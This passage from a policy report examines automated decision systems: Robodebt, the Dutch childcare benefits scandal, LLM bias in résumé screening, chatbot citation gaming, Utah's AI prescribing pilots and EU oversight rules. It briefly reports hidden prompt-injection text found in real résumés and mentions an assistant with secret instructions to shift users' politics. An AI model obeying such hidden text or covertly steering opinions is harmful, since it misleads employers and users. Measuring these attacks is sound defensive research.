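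The audit measured immediate reactions, which may not last. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram, cited by Milli and colleagues, found that the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on political hostility over up to three months. Those experiments could not detect a slower effect, in which people learn to write angrier posts because the algorithm spreads them. Twitter users could switch to the chronological feed, but this partial remedy did not change the company's objective.

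### Robodebt

Australia's government ran the Robodebt scheme between July 2015 and November 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, and the welfare department compared these reports with yearly totals from the tax office. According to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, the software divided each yearly total by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result didn't match what the person had reported.

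Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her yearly total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would treat her as having failed to report A$1,000 for every fortnight she was on benefits. The method was unreliable for anyone whose income varied, as it often does for people who need benefits for part of a year.

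The department deferred to the calculation and left recipients to disprove it. Joel Townsend, who runs a university's law clinics, told the legal magazine LSJ that the scheme "effectively shifted the onus" of proof onto recipients. Mortgage Business, a trade publication, reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. Some took out loans or drew on their retirement savings to pay. A later public inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

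Tribunals repeatedly ruled against income averaging in individual cases, and APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, says the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept the scheme for almost three more years. It later settled a class action and cancelled the debts that rested on averaging. The final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme describes the "unreality of its projected savings", so the scheme failed even as a way to save money.

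### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud (DutchNews.nl, 2024). It used risk scores to help decide whom to investigate for fraud. *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (DutchNews.nl, 2024), which covers a parliamentary inquiry into the scandal, says that officials had considered dual nationality a risk factor. Officials ordered parents to repay thousands of euros. The tax office now admits that it assumed from the start that these parents were probably not entitled to the benefit, and gave them little or no opportunity to show that they were (Dutch Tax and Customs Administration, *Compensation scheme*).

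The broadcaster RTL exposed the scandal in 2018. By January 2024 the government had recognised 33,335 people as victims, and it pays €30,000 to each affected household. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) cites a newspaper investigation which found that the finance ministry had also compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, despite warnings from its own officials. At €30,000 or more each, those payments total at least €600 million.

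Both scandals involved systems far simpler than a language model. Robodebt relied on a division and a comparison, and the Dutch system used risk scores. It took courts, journalists and official inquiries to end these practices and establish what had happened.

Both cases support the last step of the worry, that institutions come to serve measurable targets, but not the earlier steps, because nobody had to persuade the victims of anything or weaken their judgement. Recipients who took their debts to a tribunal understood the error, but the department kept using the same method on everyone else.

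The cases also bear on the argument by Kulveit and colleagues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. People on benefits have little economic leverage over a government, and officials in both countries ignored them for years. Courts and reporters eventually forced a correction anyway, so legal rights still had some force. But those rights worked slowly, and some of the harm was irreversible.

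### Why famous cases can't give a rate

We know about these two schemes because they became scandals. They show that an institution can drift away from the people it serves and that outsiders can force it back, but we can't tell from them how often either happens. Suppose governments run 1,000 automated schemes, and journalists expose two that did serious harm, which are then corrected. The list of known cases would be the same whether ten schemes had done serious harm or 200.

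Known cases are therefore weak evidence of how common drift is, and they probably make correction look more reliable than it is, because undetected faults go unreported. They also leave out the many systems that work well. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to audit a random sample of systems. They could start with the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, a public list of algorithms its agencies use, though it contains only what agencies disclose.

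Controlled experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide in advance what to test. Most of the evidence on AI in hiring comes from experiments, but few of them took place at a real employer.

### AI that prefers AI's writing

Some employers now use language models to score or rank job applications, so they can find the strongest candidates among hundreds without reading every application. Applicants also use language models to write their applications. If the scoring model gives higher scores to a certain style of writing, a candidate's score may reflect that style instead of their ability.

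In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 real résumés from before AI writing tools were common. They had language models rewrite only the summary at the top, then asked each model to choose between its own version and the original. After adjusting for writing quality, they found that major models picked their own text more often than the person's by 67 to 82 percentage points. At 67 points, a model picked its own text about 84% of the time.

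In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. If those who wrote their own had a 10% chance, the others would have about a 12% to 16% chance. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%. However, the models had only two résumé summaries to compare. An employer's system would normally also have the applicant's work history, which should make style matter less.

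It is also unclear whether models favour their own writing in particular. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had five language models choose between human and AI descriptions of the same products, academic papers and films. Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed 21,828 of these choices in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. But models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general preferences would predict, a difference within the margin of error. The test would very probably have detected a difference of five points.

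If models favour the same kind of writing, an applicant doesn't need to guess which model an employer uses, but someone who writes without AI is at a disadvantage with every employer that uses one. The low figure for human judges suggests that the models were not simply picking the text that people would find better.

### When every applicant uses AI

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested what happens when all applicants use AI. Eleven models each wrote cover letters for ten jobs, with 50 candidates per job, and nine of those models scored the applications, producing 414,000 evaluations. When the scoring models saw only the letter, letters by the most favoured model gained an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. When they also saw the CV, the largest average gain fell to 0.12. The gap between stronger and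 weaker candidates was about 2.25 points when the models scored CVs alone, so a candidate's record mattered much more than which model wrote the letter.

Small differences can still change who makes a shortlist. When the same model wrote everyone's letters, adding them pushed about two strong candidates out of the top 25. In the worst combination, the stronger candidates used a small free model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, which pushed out about two more.

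Pagan and colleagues traced most of the preference to measurable features of the writing. The scoring models strongly rewarded letters that resembled the job advertisement and, when given the CV, rewarded resemblance to it just as much. This is partly reasonable, because a good letter should address the job, but a letter can echo an advertisement without telling the employer anything new about the applicant.

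The experiment has important limitations. Candidates counted as "strong" if the scoring model itself had rated their CVs highly, and no human recruiter checked those ratings. The researchers also matched CVs to jobs that their owners had never applied for. They suggest that the bias hurts poorer applicants, who may have to run a small model on their own laptop, but many people without a subscription would probably use the free version of a commercial chatbot instead.

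Evidence from a real labour market is more reassuring about overall outcomes. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) analysed applications on Freelancer.com and found that AI made cover letters less informative to employers, but found no evidence that overall hiring rates or wages changed. Pagan and colleagues cite another analysis of the same website, which concluded that AI-written applications led employers to hire high-ability workers 19% less often. Both findings could be true, since employers can fill the same number of jobs at the same pay with less suitable people.

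### Applicants who change for the machine

Applicants also adapt to what they think will score well in an automated assessment. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people. When people believed that AI would assess them, they presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than when they expected a human assessor.

In one study, people rated how analytical their approach to tasks was on a seven-point scale. They averaged 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 for a human assessor and 5.85 for an AI, a larger shift for the AI than for the human. Under a hypothetical rule that accepted everyone who scored above six, 27% of participants would have been accepted only if AI assessed them. That figure depends on the cut-off, and most employers would not hire on a single self-rating.

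The participants were responding to a belief about AI that may be wrong. When the researchers asked people to think of reasons why an algorithm might also value emotion and intuition, the effect disappeared. An employer could use this to get more honest answers, but explaining exactly what a tool scores highly would give applicants a new target. Telling people that a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but didn't remove it, so that human may be choosing among applicants who have already changed how they present themselves to suit the software.

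Some applicants add text that only a machine will read. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found such hidden text in about 1% of 196,682 real résumés.

The same pressure could affect a planning consultation. A resident who learns that software sorts objections by topic may write only about topics she expects it to recognise and leave out other concerns, such as a blocked drain beside a meadow.

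### Web pages written for chatbots

Companies are also writing web pages for AI services that answer questions and cite sources. The Atlantic's *Your Search Results Are Getting Sloptimized* (2026) reports that Shopify, which sells software for online shops, has published at least 60 ranked lists of such software and put itself first in all of them. Kapelke (2025), in *GEO Is the New SEO*, describes a marketing firm, First Page Sage, with about 70 web pages designed to get AI services to present it as the best in its field. When asked for the best agency in one industry, ChatGPT consistently listed the firm near the top and cited the firm's own website as evidence.

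Marketers call this generative engine optimisation. The Star's *Chatbots are the new influencers brands must woo* (2026) notes that some people see it as an extension of companies' decades-old efforts to rank highly on Google. But a chatbot may give a single recommendation where a search page shows competing links, which makes it easier for a user to accept a company's praise of itself without noticing its source.

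Much of the advice that these marketers sell doesn't seem to work. For *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), Chen and Koudas collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. In their main set of questions, which was about home internet, pages with an FAQ section received 18% more citations than pages without one. But popular websites are more likely to have these sections, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared pages within the same website. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026), which analysed two million citations, similarly found that the apparent benefit of these tricks mostly reflected the website's standing.

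ChatGPT cited pages more often if their titles and paragraphs closely matched the questions people asked. Writing pages this way may also help human readers. But the measured features of a page explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same website. Whether ChatGPT's own search had found the page explained 32%.

A good page may also not be enough to compete with a famous name. ChatGPT had no supporting page in 46% of the cases where it named a brand. In controlled experiments, changing brand names altered the ranking of products with identical facts. A small company with a better product could therefore lose customers to one the model learned about in training. Chen and Koudas did not test whether people made worse purchases as a result.

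AI services may be starting to correct this problem. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* reports that AI services' citations of companies' self-promotional lists fell 30% in one month. Seer is a marketing agency that advises clients on AI search, and one month is too short to establish a trend. If the fall continues, AI companies will have reduced the problem because unreliable answers threaten their product, which is how sceptics of the drift theory expect competition to work.

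### Prescribing with less and less review

Utah is running pilots in which AI takes over some prescribing from doctors. Supporters say this will save patients time and money, especially in rural areas with few doctors, while critics fear errors and misuse, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). In the first pilot, which began in December 2025, a system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 190 common drugs. The pilot excludes painkillers and ADHD drugs, and a human doctor must have issued the original prescription.

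A newer pilot lets Nolla Health's AI issue initial prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after it makes them, and from then on reviews only a weekly sample.

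This design is far more cautious than Robodebt, which sent out debts first and left people to find the errors. Starting with low-risk treatments and full review makes sense, and checking every acne cream forever would waste doctors' time. It is too early to say how patients have fared.

The schedule is better at finding common errors than rare ones. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 200, the chance of at least one mistake is 39% among the first 100 patients and 92% among the first 500. At one patient in 1,000, the chance among the first 500 is only 39%, and a weekly sample of 20 patients would include a mistake about once a year. These figures assume that the physician recognises every mistake she sees.

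Responsibility could also become unclear as review loosens. A pharmacy professor told Drug Topics (2026) that in later phases of the Doctronic pilot, the AI will decide alone but a company physician will still be listed as the prescriber. Doctronic has accepted that it and its physicians are liable for problems. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

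### European rules on manipulation and oversight

The European Union's AI Act has rules on both persuasion and over-reliance. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The ban would probably not cover a chatbot that openly argues for a policy with mostly accurate facts, even if it selects them one-sidedly. Ordinary flattery is also hard to fit into the ban, because a company may not have intended it and the harm in each conversation is usually small. An assistant with secret instructions to change users' politics looks more like deception, but a regulator would still have to show significant harm. In the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, such an assistant barely changed opinions.

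Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including tools for screening job applicants. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and remain aware of automation bias. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July delayed them, according to the law firm Cooley. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, according to Leaseurope, a European trade association. Employers that screen applicants with AI therefore have 16 more months before the oversight duties apply.

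### Does human oversight catch errors?

Awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 emphasises, has a poor record as a safeguard. Training did not prevent the bias in the older studies of automation, and general warnings did not protect people from biased autocomplete. Oversight worked better when people had expertise, as in the lung pathology trial, or specific help, such as the traffic light that showed physicians which recommendations to doubt. Regulators might therefore achieve more by requiring companies to test whether reviewers catch planted errors than by requiring reviewers to be aware of the bias.

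Reviewers also have to see the errors. Pagan and colleagues point out that an employer who reads only the applications the AI ranks highest will never meet the strong candidates it rejected. An interview may expose a weak candidate who gets through, but it can't correct a mistaken rejection, and the rejected candidate will probably never learn the reason.

Employers could reduce this problem by reading some rejected applications at random. In the worst combination in Pagan's experiment, about four of the 25 rejected candidates would have made the shortlist on their CVs alone. A recruiter who read five of the 25 would have a 62% chance of reading at least one of those four, but would still have to recognise that the candidate deserved a place.

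Even a reviewer who spots an error may be unable to correct it. According to the Algorithm Register, software only sorts the claims in the Dutch compensation scheme, and employees review every case and may depart from the software's result. Yet the ministry reportedly paid at least 20,000 people in error after officials had warned about the problem. The mistakes may have come from generous rules rather than the software, but in either case the warnings did not stop the payments. Robodebt similarly continued after tribunals had ruled against its method. In the PlanAI trials, by contrast, Greenwich staff found comments attached to the wrong policies while checking the output before the council relied on it, when the errors were still easy to correct.
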